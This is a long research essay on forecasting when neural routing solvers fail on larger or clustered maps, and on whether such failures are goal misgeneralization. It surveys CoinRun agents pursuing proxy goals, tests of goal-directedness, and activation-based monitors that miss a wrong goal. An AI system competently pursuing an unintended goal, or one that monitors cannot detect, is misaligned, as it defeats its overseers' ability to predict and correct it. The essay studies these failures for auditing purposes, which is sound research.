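If r = 0.95 and θ = 0.2, for example, the limit would be about 31 squares. These values are invented, and the network's plan probably fades less regularly, but even a rough estimate could have been tested against the actual limit.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues made one prediction from the mechanism itself, that the network would choose a longer path if that path had a head start. Training penalizes every step, so the network should prefer short paths, but they found nothing in the path channels that measures length. The network seems to choose short paths because they usually connect a box to a target first.

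They tested this by placing two unfinished plans in the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both plans needed two more squares, the network chose the longer one, whose activation arrived more strongly. When the longer plan needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. The prediction was correct, but testing it required editing the activations as well as designing a new puzzle.

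The two studies differ on how much the network resembles a planner. The first found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans, though its authors had little confidence in this negative result. The second argues that the path activations work somewhat like a value function, which scores how good each move is, and calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The researchers still cannot predict when the network will switch from one box to another, and moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan for no apparent reason.

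### What carries over to routing solvers

Instead of comparing only AM, POMO and LEHD, researchers could follow the bracket experiment and train many copies of POMO that do equally well on 100 cities. They could then measure the copies' internals at that size and predict which will have the smallest gaps on 1,000 cities. The measurements would be useful only if they distinguished between copies with the same settings, since the settings alone may predict the differences between the others.

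One obstacle is the compute needed for training. The bracket networks have at most 153,000 parameters, and training the whole set took about 25 hours on a modern graphics processor. Routing solvers are larger, so training a similar set would probably take much more compute.

Choosing what to predict is also harder for routing solvers. In the bracket task, many networks clearly follow one of two known rules. A routing solver's gap can take any value, and no one has listed the rules that POMO might apply to a large map. Researchers could begin with a simpler target, such as whether a new copy will sweep clockwise or anticlockwise.

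Counterfactual simulation would be difficult to apply to whole tours because it needs an account of how the network reaches correct answers, and none exists for POMO. For LEHD, researchers could check whether the direction of the final city affects the next choice on an unfamiliar map as it does on familiar ones. The solver might be more likely to depart from the shortest tour at steps where the effect differs. This check could locate mistakes within a tour but not predict them, because the solver would have to run on the new map first.

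The Sokoban repair closely resembles scaling attention scores for larger maps in routing. Both strengthen a signal that weakens as problems grow. In routing, however, the scaling factor comes from a general formula, and the benefits have been modest and uneven. The Sokoban researchers first traced the fading signal and the weights that carried it, so they knew what to strengthen.

LEHD's look-ahead is a good candidate for the same approach. The probes that decode its later choices become less accurate on larger maps. Researchers could measure this decline on maps of up to 100 cities, use it to estimate LEHD's gap at 1,000 cities on several layouts, and publish the estimates before running the solver. They would first need to show that the decline is related to the gap, because the accuracy of other probes has predicted generalization poorly.

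## Would simpler checks give the same warning?

New routing instances are easy to generate and quick to score, so anyone who doubts that a solver can handle large or clustered maps can run it on some and measure the optimality gap, without a theory of what the network is doing. Such a test shows within minutes that POMO fails at 1,000 cities, which no analysis of its internals has predicted.

For uniformly distributed cities, the test doesn't need a reference solver. Li and Zhang note in *Learning-Based TSP-Solvers Tend to Be Overly Greedy* (2025) that the length of the shortest tour through n random cities in a unit square approaches 0.7124 · √n as n grows. For 1,000 cities this gives about 22.5, though the square's edges make the true average slightly higher. Tours about 50% longer than this, like POMO's, are easy to spot.

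The usual objection to testing is that it covers only the shifts someone thought of. POMO's large gap on two narrow stripes of customers nearly disappears when the stripes are wider, so a tester could easily miss it. POMO also still beats AM at 200 cities but loses to it at 1,000, so a test on a mild shift can give the wrong ranking for a larger one.

Most internal measurements, like simpler checks, depend on someone choosing which shift to test, so they have less of an advantage than they seem to. Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared LEHD's leading dimensions at 20 and 100 cities because they already suspected that size mattered. To warn of a shift nobody foresaw, researchers would have to work out from familiar maps alone what kind of map the solver cannot handle.

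Users can also catch some unforeseen failures as they happen by running a fast heuristic alongside the solver and keeping the shorter tour. Random insertion, with average gaps of 11% to 16% on benchmark maps, would expose POMO's failure at 1,000 cities but would miss a solver with an 8% gap. LKH-3 would expose smaller gaps, but a user who runs it on every instance has little need for a learned solver. *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems* (2024) notes that a new type of problem may have no traditional solver, so the case against relying on this check is stronger for such problems than for the TSP.

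Geometric checks on the finished tour take even less computation, but they can mislead. A tour that visits the convex hull's cities out of order cannot be the shortest. On 100 clustered cities, Askari and colleagues measured a higher rate of these violations for LEHD (12.7%) than for POMO (8.3%), although LEHD's gap was much smaller. POMO's clockwise sweep tends to keep the hull cities in order even when the rest of the tour is poor.

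### Searching for hard instances

An automatic search can find instances a solver handles badly that no tester would have thought of. *Collaboration!* recommends that logistics companies run such a search as a sanity check before deploying a solver, to measure the solver's worst performance near ordinary inputs. Any set of customers is a valid routing problem, so the instances the search finds are not corrupted data.

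The search has to distinguish a solver that got worse from a problem that got harder. Geisler and colleagues added cities in a way that kept the shortest tour known. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another method by Lu and colleagues that lowers the cost of some legs. The old shortest tour is still available and costs no more than before, so the optimum cannot rise. Suppose the optimum is 100 and the solver's tour costs 110. If the solver returns a tour that costs 120 after some legs are made cheaper, its gap has grown from 10% to at least 20%, which can be established without solving the new instance.

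This guarantee rules out many instances that might also fool the solver. It also suits solvers that take a table of distances as input better than it suits AM, POMO or LEHD, which take coordinates, because moving a city on a flat map changes many distances at once.

Such a search usually stays close to its starting instances, so one that begins with 100 uniformly distributed cities is unlikely to reveal what happens with 1,000. It also shows that a failure is possible, but not how often users would encounter it.

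### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to measure how much a new map differs from the training maps. Li and Zhang suspected that solvers trained on uniform maps rely too heavily on going to the nearest city, so they defined a map's nearest-neighbour density:

density = (cities next to their nearest neighbour on the shortest tour) / (all cities)

With 50 cities, the density averages 0.87 on uniform maps and 0.76 on "scale-free" maps, which are much less evenly laid out. Li and Zhang ran a transformer solver on 10,000 uniform maps of 50 cities and counted a tour as defective if its gap exceeded 0.1%. The solver generally produced more defective tours on low-density maps. This threshold is very strict, so the result concerns small errors more than the large failures seen at 1,000 cities.

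Low density may also mark maps that are hard for any greedy method, but greedy methods can do poorly on high-density maps too. For cities on a line at 0, 1, −1.5 and 4, the tour that visits them in the order 0, 1, 4, −1.5 and returns to 0 is as short as possible. Every city on this tour is next to its nearest neighbour, so the density is 1. Yet the nearest-neighbour rule, starting from 0, produces a tour 18% longer.

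Density is hard to use as a warning, mainly because computing it requires the shortest tour. Anyone who has that tour can measure the solver's gap directly.

The density does help explain why uniform test sets reveal so little. Its spread narrows as the number of cities grows, so large uniform maps have similar densities, and adding more of them to a test adds little variety. Li and Zhang also argue that no efficient method of generating extra training maps can cover every case unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

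Simpler measurements, such as the number of cities or their average spacing, can be computed without a solution. But a useful warning has to include something about the solver, because any measurement of the map alone gives the same warning for every solver trained on the same data. At 1,000 cities, for example, the warning would be the same for POMO and LEHD, although only POMO fails badly there.

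### The solver's own confidence

Recording a solver's probabilities takes no extra computation. AM's choices have higher entropy on unfamiliar sizes, so high entropy might be a warning sign. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) tracked entropy at each step in the orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a limited budget chooses which stops to visit. On instances with 500 and 1,000 stops, the paper's training method led to less uncertain choices early in the route than two alternatives did. The paper uses this result to help explain why its method generalizes, not to flag bad routes.

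Another packing and routing study suggests that confidence will miss some failures. In *ASAP*, Fang, Weng and Ban (2025) argue that after a shift, a policy can still shortlist promising actions even when it no longer picks the best one. Their main evidence comes from packing boxes into a container, where the policy must place each box before seeing the next. They estimated the best placement with a tree search that simulated many possible sequences of later boxes.

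On shifted sets of box sizes, the policy's three most probable placements included the search's choice more than 65% of the time. When the search was restricted to the policy's shortlist, it filled at most 0.3 percentage points less of the container. Less probable placements were still generally worse, but the probabilities no longer matched how often each placement was best. The search used the trained policy to simulate later placements, so it may have favoured that policy's choices.

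Fang and colleagues then built solvers in which one policy proposes a shortlist and another chooses from it. On 1,000 clustered cities, this reduced POMO's gap from 57.3% to 47.9%. Retraining only the choosing policy on clustered maps of 100 cities reduced it further to 40.0%, whereas retraining ordinary POMO raised its gap to 68.2%. The shortlist seems to carry over better than the final choice, although a 40% gap is still very large.

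For confidence, this implies that a solver can look as sure as usual while ranking its best few options wrongly. Suppose it gives three cities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The entropy is

−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.3 · ln 0.3 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.90

whichever city is best. If the top city was usually right in training but the runner-up is right on the new map, the solver makes a mistake with no change in entropy. This is an inference, since Fang and colleagues did not test confidence as a warning.

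High entropy can also be harmless. A TSP tour has the same length in both directions, so a perfect solver could reasonably split its probability between two cities at the first step. Any internal method should still have to outperform confidence, as the method of Huang, Tao and colleagues did on most of their language-model tests.

### Disagreement between networks

Separately trained networks may reach the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, used this idea to predict which of several control policies would cope with new conditions. For each pair of networks, they calculated the greatest disagreement anywhere in a chosen range of inputs:

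D(N₁, N₂) = the largest distance between N₁(x) and N₂(x), over every input x in the range

This value comes from a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in the range produces a disagreement above a given level or returns an input that does. Running the verifier at different levels narrows down the maximum disagreement. A network's score is its average D with the others. The method removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats until the remaining networks have similar scores.

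In one experiment, 16 networks had learned to balance a pole on a cart that stayed within 2.4 units of the centre of a platform. Amir and colleagues applied the method to positions up to 10 units from the centre, and it kept three networks. When they tested all 16 on a longer, shifted platform, 11 did poorly, and the method had already removed all 11. If three networks had been picked at random, all three would have done well about once in 56 tries.

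Another experiment used Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its initial sending rate was at most 1.5 times the link's capacity in training, but could be up to eight times in the new conditions. Nine of 16 networks failed under these conditions. The method removed all nine and kept only the best performer.

These are advance predictions about networks that differed only in their random seeds and had all done well in training. They require someone to specify the new range of inputs, and exact verification is much harder for large networks. When Amir and colleagues replaced the verifier with a faster, approximate search, the search underestimated the disagreements and in most cases kept networks that generalized poorly. The method ranks networks but does not identify the instances on which a given network will fail.

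Two excellent routing solvers that follow the same tour in opposite directions would disagree about almost every next city. Comparing the legs of their finished tours would avoid this problem. But if every copy of POMO learned the same flawed rule from uniform maps, they might agree even when they are all wrong.

Disagreement can sometimes estimate the error rate. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that two image classifiers trained with different seeds disagree on new images about as often as each one is wrong. This is surprising because two classifiers that are each wrong on a share ε of the images could disagree on any share from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if their mistakes never overlap.

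The match between the networks' disagreement and their error rate depends on calibration, meaning that answers given a 70% probability by the networks' combined prediction are right about 70% of the time. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) found that calibration can worsen as disagreement grows, which is when a warning matters most. Checking calibration on new data requires correct answers. In routing, those would be near-optimal tours, which could be used to measure the solver's optimality gap directly.

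### Choosing a solver for each instance

In *Neural Solver Selection for Combinatorial Optimization*, Gao, Shang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict which of several solvers would do best on an instance before running any of them. They trained it on the solvers' results on 10,000 synthetic instances with 50 to 500 cities or customers, then tested it on public benchmark instances with up to about 1,000. The table gives average gaps in per cent.

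| Method | TSPLIB | CVRPLIB |
|---|---|---|
| Best single solver | 1.95 | 6.10 |
| Solver chosen from hand-made features | 1.83 | 6.35 |
| Solver chosen by the selection network | 1.33 | 5.76 |
| Selection network's top two, keeping the better result | 1.07 | 5.39 |
| Every solver, keeping the best result | 0.89 | 5.10 |

Choosing one solver without any information about the solvers' internals achieves 58% of the possible improvement on TSPLIB and 34% on CVRPLIB. Running all seven TSP solvers takes 9.1 seconds per instance, while running only the selected one takes 1.3 seconds.

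Gao and colleagues also ran extra solvers on only the 20% of instances where the selection network was least confident. This gave 27% of the benefit of running two solvers on every instance in TSPLIB, and 35% in CVRPLIB. Choosing 20% of instances at random would give about 20%, so this network's confidence helps identify the instances that benefit from extra solvers, but only modestly.

The selection network's predictions are relative, so they can identify the best available solver for an instance without showing whether all the solvers will do badly on it.

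### How many alarms are right

Any of these checks can be good at separating failures from successes and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a solver fails on 100 of 1,000 instances. A warning that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 10% of the other instances produces

0.8 × 100 = 80 correct alarms

0.1 × 900 = 90 false alarms

Of the 170 alarms, 80 (47%) are correct, and the warning misses 20 failures. As with the language model's rare errors, the share of correct alarms falls when failures are rarer. With ten failures in 1,000, only 7% of the alarms are correct.

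Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the user reruns each flagged instance with LKH-3, a false alarm wastes some computing time, and sending 17% of the instances to a slower solver may be worthwhile. If a planner has to inspect each flagged route by hand, 90 unnecessary inspections may be a bigger burden than the failures the alarms help to prevent.

### What a fair test would need

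A fair test of interpretability needs many solvers, including copies of the same design trained with different random seeds or on different maps. If the solvers differed only in design, a forecaster could succeed by knowing that LEHD usually beats POMO. Varying only the seed would leave out failures that all the copies share because of their training data.

Researchers would measure each solver's internals on familiar maps and record their forecasts for the new maps before anyone ran the solvers on them. Someone else should choose some of the new maps, so that the test includes shifts the forecasters did not expect.

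The simpler checks should be used to make forecasts for the same solvers and maps. They should include the solver's gap at the training size, its gap on slightly larger maps, its entropy and its disagreement with other copies. They should also include a forecast based only on the design and training settings, because in the bracket experiment such a forecast beat one based on the attention heads on randomly chosen networks.

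The test also needs a score chosen in advance. One option is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of failure and o is 1 if the solver fails and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. With 100 failures in 1,000 instances, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.090. If the warning in the example becomes a forecast of 47% for flagged instances and 2.4% for the rest, it scores 0.062. An internal method should beat both the constant forecast and the best simple check.

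Of the published studies, the one by Amir and colleagues is closest to this design because they ranked many networks for new conditions before testing them. However, they did not explain how the networks work or vary the training data, and they compared their method only with approximate versions of itself. The bracket experiment by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues included internal measurements and a competing forecast based on the training settings, but it did not test confidence or disagreement and did not involve routing problems.

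## Are these failures goal misgeneralization?

Correctly predicting that a solver will build long tours doesn't tell us what kind of failure to expect. The solver may be incompetent on the new map, or it may still be doing something well that went along with short tours in training but no longer does. The second kind of failure would be goal misgeneralization. Most routing failures look like incompetence. The best candidate for goal misgeneralization is AM's failure on some large maps, where its tours keep a perfectly regular outline but become much too long. However, a simpler explanation fits that result at least as well.

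### Two ways to fail on new inputs

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail outside its training distribution. In capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. In goal misgeneralization, it competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one.

To explain why the difference matters, they describe a policy that plans using two learned models, one that predicts the result of each action and one that scores those results. Better predictions usually make the policy more competent in new conditions. But if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong outcome.

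*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) says that a reinforcement learning agent's goal misgeneralizes if the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. This definition applies directly to AM and POMO, which are rewarded in training for short tours, but does not cover LEHD, which learned by copying solved tours.

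Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition for any trained system. It has three conditions:

1. The system is capable of the intended task in the new setting.
2. Its behaviour in that setting does not accomplish the intended task.
3. Its behaviour does accomplish some other task.

One provisional definition counts a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be much faster than training a new system from scratch.

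One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know, and in training it can follow a partner bot that visits them in the right order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. It showed goal misgeneralization when they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. It skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random.

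Another example is closer to a size shift. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid where it earns a point for each apple, loses one whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, with monsters almost always present, and test episodes lasted 200. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but this one kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps didn't have this problem. A longer problem of the same kind can therefore reveal an unintended goal, so we can't rule out goal misgeneralization in routing just because only the number of cities changes.

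### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player's character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle and dies, or after 1,000 steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

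Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps. The coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end, so an agent whose goal was to reach the coin would have behaved identically to one whose goal was only to go right. They then placed the coin at a random reachable point in each test level. The agent still went to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. In the recordings on the web page *coinrun videos*, an agent trained in the same way dodges monsters and obstacles, and the episode eventually times out with no reward.

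In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained by the same recipe collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent earned almost the same reward as with a visible one. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin may have had a small influence.

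The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues' agent learned to collect the coin anywhere, even though they varied its position only within the last 20% of the level.

Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't pursuing it, but the agent could have been trying either to move right or to reach the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall. So the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value reaching the wall.

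### Agents and devices

In CoinRun, people can see that the agent is competent. Langosco and colleagues wanted a formal test, and they adapted one from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. It compares two ways to explain a trajectory τ, the sequence of moves that a system makes. An "agent" explanation assumes that the system pursues some reward R. A "device" explanation assumes that it follows some fixed rule d from inputs to outputs. The test averages over many possible rewards and many possible rules:

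p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d)

Here η is the weight given to each reward or rule before seeing any moves. If the two kinds of explanation start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

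Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. Each possible reward was for reaching a particular accessible square. Each possible rule set the move according to the type of square directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. Both kinds of explanation allowed for occasional random moves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

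| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path to the goal's usual place, and the goal is there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Takes the shortest path to the usual place, but the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Takes the shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

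The test separated the capability failure from the goal failure. It gave the goal failure the same probability as the two successes, so distinguishing it from them also requires the reward. The researchers scripted all four behaviours instead of taking them from trained networks, which made the cases unusually clean. They did not compute the probabilities for CoinRun, and note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

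Some behaviour in the original experiments by Orseau and colleagues looks more like a routing solver's. They moved a triangle around a grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. The test confidently classified the triangle as a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps or turned whenever it met a wall. It classified the triangle as an agent when it reached a balloon, even though it took 66 steps and could have taken 36. A route can therefore be good evidence of a goal even if it is inefficient, and tidy, repetitive movement can be evidence of a fixed rule.

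### Regular outlines and long tours

A routing solver with a misgeneralized goal would have to do something other than shorten tours, and do it well. One possibility is visiting the convex-hull cities in their order around the hull. The shortest tour must also do this, because it never crosses itself. If the hull cities are A, B, C and D in that order, a tour that visits them as A, C, B, D has to cross itself, because its path from A to C separates B from D.

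Keeping this order doesn't guarantee a short tour. Suppose there are four cities at the corners of a unit square and a fifth 0.1 above the midpoint of the bottom edge. A tour that visits the fifth city between the two bottom corners has a length of 4.02. A tour that visits it between the two top corners has a length of 5.06, which is 26% more. Both tours visit the corners in order, and neither crosses itself.

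Askari and colleagues measured how often each solver breaks the hull order. The table shows their results for the expansion shape, in per cent.

| Solver | Gap, 200 cities | Order broken, 200 | Gap, 500 cities | Order broken, 500 | Gap, 1,000 cities | Order broken, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 7.1 | 0 | 18.3 | 0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| POMO | 3.6 | 0.02 | 34.7 | 1.7 | 56.9 | 7 |
| LEHD | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 13 |

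On 500 cities, AM never breaks the order and POMO breaks it in only 1.7% of cases, yet their tours are 18.3% and 34.7% too long, respectively. LEHD breaks it twice as often as POMO but has by far the shortest tours of the three. Askari and colleagues conclude that preserving this coarse structure isn't enough to produce a short tour. They don't describe any of these results as goal misgeneralization, so both readings below are interpretations.

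### A proxy goal or a fixed sweep

On one reading, AM has learned to keep a regular outline as a proxy for a short tour. The two went together in training. On 100 uniform cities, AM breaks the hull order in 0.03% of cases and POMO in 0.08%. As expansion maps grow from 200 to 1,000 cities, AM's outline stays perfect while its gap more than quadruples, much as the CoinRun agent still reached the end of the level but no longer got the coin. AM is very unlikely to keep the outline by chance, because a tour that visited h hull cities in random order would get the order right with probability 2/(h − 1)!, or about one in 181,000 for ten hull cities.

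On the other reading, the regular outline is a by-product of AM's usual sweep around the map, which serves no goal. A solver that visited cities strictly by their direction from a point inside the map would always visit the hull cities in the right order, even if it had no information about which cities were on the hull.

But a strict sweep can't be the whole explanation. If 500 cities are scattered evenly over a disc of area 1, two cities neighbouring in direction differ in their distance from the centre by 0.15 on average. A strict sweep would therefore be at least 500 × 0.15 = 75 long, more than four times the length of the shortest tour. AM's gap is only about 21% on 500 uniform cities, so it must also be choosing sensibly among nearby cities.

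The results on clustered maps count against the proxy reading. With 500 clustered cities, AM breaks the hull order in 25% of cases and POMO in 60%. Even if either solver were aiming for a regular outline, it would be doing so badly, which would still be a capability failure. On 1,000 uniform cities, POMO breaks the order in 32% of cases and its tours are full of crossings, so it's hard to name anything it does well.

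The hull also contains very few cities, only about 16 on a uniform map of 500. A solver could keep those 16 in order and visit the other 484 in almost any order, so hull order captures only a small part of what AM does.

Changes to the networks also provide indirect evidence. In the CVRP tests by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, a larger decoder improved POMO's results on large instances. By Ngo and colleagues' argument, extra capability should be less likely to help a policy that is pursuing the wrong goal, so this improvement fits a capability failure better than goal misgeneralization. But the CVRP is a different problem, and the larger decoder may also have changed the goal the network learned.

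The fixed sweep, combined with a preference for nearby cities, therefore seems the more likely reading, though nobody has tested the two against each other. One way to do so would be to force a solver off its path. Suppose there are 16 hull cities, numbered in the solver's direction of travel, and it has visited the first five. Researchers could force it to jump to an interior city near hull city 12 and then let it continue:

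- If its goal is a regular outline, the next hull city it visits should be number 6, even though that means going back.
- If it sweeps from wherever it happens to be, it should go on to 12 or 13 and leave 6 to 11 for later.
- If it is trying to keep the tour short, it may also start with 12, but the rest of its tour should be close to the shortest possible completion.

Askari and colleagues forced LEHD to take its second choice when they tested its look-ahead, so the experiment could reuse most of their method. The jump would have to be repeated on maps of the training size, to check whether the solver behaves strangely only because it has never been in such a position.

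Researchers could also score competence and goals separately, as studies of game-playing agents do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well a policy does on the suspected proxy goal, which is never used in training, to check that a low score doesn't come from incompetence. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. They measured competence by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about four for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. They measured preference by which object the agent reached first. Changing only the random seed in training changed some agents' preferences. If hull order is a learned proxy, copies of AM trained with different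 seeds might also differ in how well they keep it, while having similar gaps at 100 cities.

### What the mask hides

Shah and colleagues look for capabilities that a system visibly retains in the new setting. The most visible candidate in a routing solver is producing valid tours, but valid tours are no evidence that the solver has retained any capability. A mask outside the network ensures that the solver visits every city once and, in the CVRP, never overloads the vehicle. Even a network with random weights would produce valid tours.

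The mask also makes it hard to tell whether the network has learned to avoid visited cities. It applies in training too, so AM and POMO never choose a visited city and are never trained on the result. A network might give high scores to visited cities, and its tours wouldn't show it.

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the wall stopped the agent whatever it was heading for, and its tendency to keep going right became visible only when it could pass through the wall. Researchers could test routing solvers in a similar way by recording how much probability a solver would give to forbidden cities without the mask, first at the training size and then on larger maps. If that share rose sharply, the mask would be hiding a growing capability failure. However, Afifi's comparison of policies trained with and without a hard mask suggests that the mask also shapes what a network learns, so the result would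 need careful interpretation. The test wouldn't work on LEHD, which removes visited cities from its input.

### Does a network that picks the next city have a goal?

One could object that the word "goal" has no clear meaning for these solvers. POMO only scores possible next cities. It has no memory of its own plans, and nobody has found a representation of tour length that it minimizes.

The definitions by Langosco, Shah and their colleagues don't require a system to represent its goal internally. For Shah and colleagues, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without search. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short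 and predicts a lot of its behaviour. By the same reasoning, "it wants a short tour" describes POMO well on 100 uniformly distributed cities, where its tours are nearly optimal. At 1,000 cities that description predicts POMO's choices badly, and the question is whether some other goal would predict them better than a fixed rule does.

A more serious problem is that behavioural definitions can count too much as a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes one such definition because it would make any agent goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. If a mouse cannot reach the cheese, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Similarly, the mask in routing forces every solver to visit every city, so a careless definition would credit even a random solver with that goal. And if the possible rewards included one for visiting the cities in exactly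 the order the solver chose, every tour would score perfectly. An agents-and-devices test for routing would therefore have to fix a short list of plausible goals in advance, such as short tours, regular outlines and few crossings, and compare them with equally simple rules.

Calling these failures goal misgeneralization would also require a standard for failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward. In routing, the choice of standard matters a great deal. AM's gap of 18.3% on 500 expansion cities is poor compared with LEHD's 2.7%, but smaller than the nearest-neighbour rule's usual 25%. A tour that visited 500 uniform cities in random order would be about sixteen times as long as the shortest one. By that standard, AM is still very good at making tours short and hasn't clearly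 lost the intended goal.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task, which is again a matter of degree. Retraining POMO's encoder on large instances removed most of its CVRP gap at 1,000 customers, which suggests that some tuning may be enough for good performance. Whether that tuning is quick enough to count depends on how long a new network would take to learn the same thing from scratch. Even if POMO met this requirement, it would still not be competently pursuing a goal when it fails.

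Ngo and colleagues also describe a stricter notion, which concerns the network's internal computation. A policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. No experiment has found such planning in AM or POMO. LEHD's look-ahead comes closer, but may not involve comparing complete routes.

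## What do these results suggest for auditing learned policies?

An auditor of a learned policy tries to find out whether the policy will behave as intended in conditions its developers haven't tried. For routing solvers, changing the inputs and measuring the results has given clearer warnings than inspecting the network, and evidence from other policies mostly supports this. Researchers could not detect a wrong goal in time from a game-playing agent's internals, although they could read one directly from a policy built as a decision tree. For language models, tools that read activations help in some audits for behaviour that researchers planted, but they have not yet helped predict behaviour that arose without being planted.

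### Asking for help too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent with the wrong goal could recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help. They trained an agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, then moved the coin. Whenever the agent asked for help, a supervisor agent trained on levels with moved coins chose the next action.

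The first five triggers used the agent's action probabilities, such as their entropy or the highest probability, with thresholds taken from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its top probability was among the lowest 20% from training. It then asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels too, so moving the coin had barely changed its overall confidence.

Over 1,000 test levels, the agent collected the coin more often with any of these triggers than without help. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, where the coin used to be, usually after it had already made its mistake. It rarely requested help when it came to the coin earlier in the level.

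Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what the training data look like and scores how unusual new data are. It did barely better than the first five triggers when given the screen image, but clearly better when given the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer.

However, asking at random moments worked about as well as using the activation-based detector and significantly better than using the five probability triggers. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. The detector also triggered requests throughout the level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin's appearance. Without the random baseline, they might have concluded that the detector was detecting the misplaced coin.

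### A concept the network never learned

To see how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when the supervisor should take over. Unlike the earlier triggers, these were trained on levels with moved coins. One took the screen as input, and the other took only the first agent's activations.

| What the policy saw | Requests when the coin was present (%) | Requests when it was absent (%) |
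|---|---|---|
| Screen | 11.4 | 0 |
| Agent's activations | 6.1 | 13.4 |

Both policies did far better than the random baseline, but only the one that saw the screen responded to the coin. The other tended to ask near ledges, where the agent might otherwise jump over a coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

If they are right, a better detector would not have solved the problem. Let h(x) be the activations that a screen x produces. If two screens x and x′ differ only in where the coin is, and the network ignores the coin, then h(x) = h(x′). Any monitor g that reads only these activations must give both screens the same score:

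g(h(x)) = g(h(x′))

The agent didn't need to represent the coin in training, because it could earn the full reward by avoiding obstacles and going right. An auditor who examined it only on training levels could easily miss this, because the coin was always beside the wall, and a probe trained to predict the coin's position could succeed by reading the wall's position. The probe would fail only after someone moved the coin. The auditor would also need to think of checking for the coin, since a list of the features in a network doesn't include the ones it lacks.

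"At all" may be too strong. The evidence comes from one layer, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning could fail to use information that is present but hard to extract. The coin may also have slightly influenced Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent. A direct probe for the coin's position, trained on levels where the position varies, would be a better test.

### A policy that people can read

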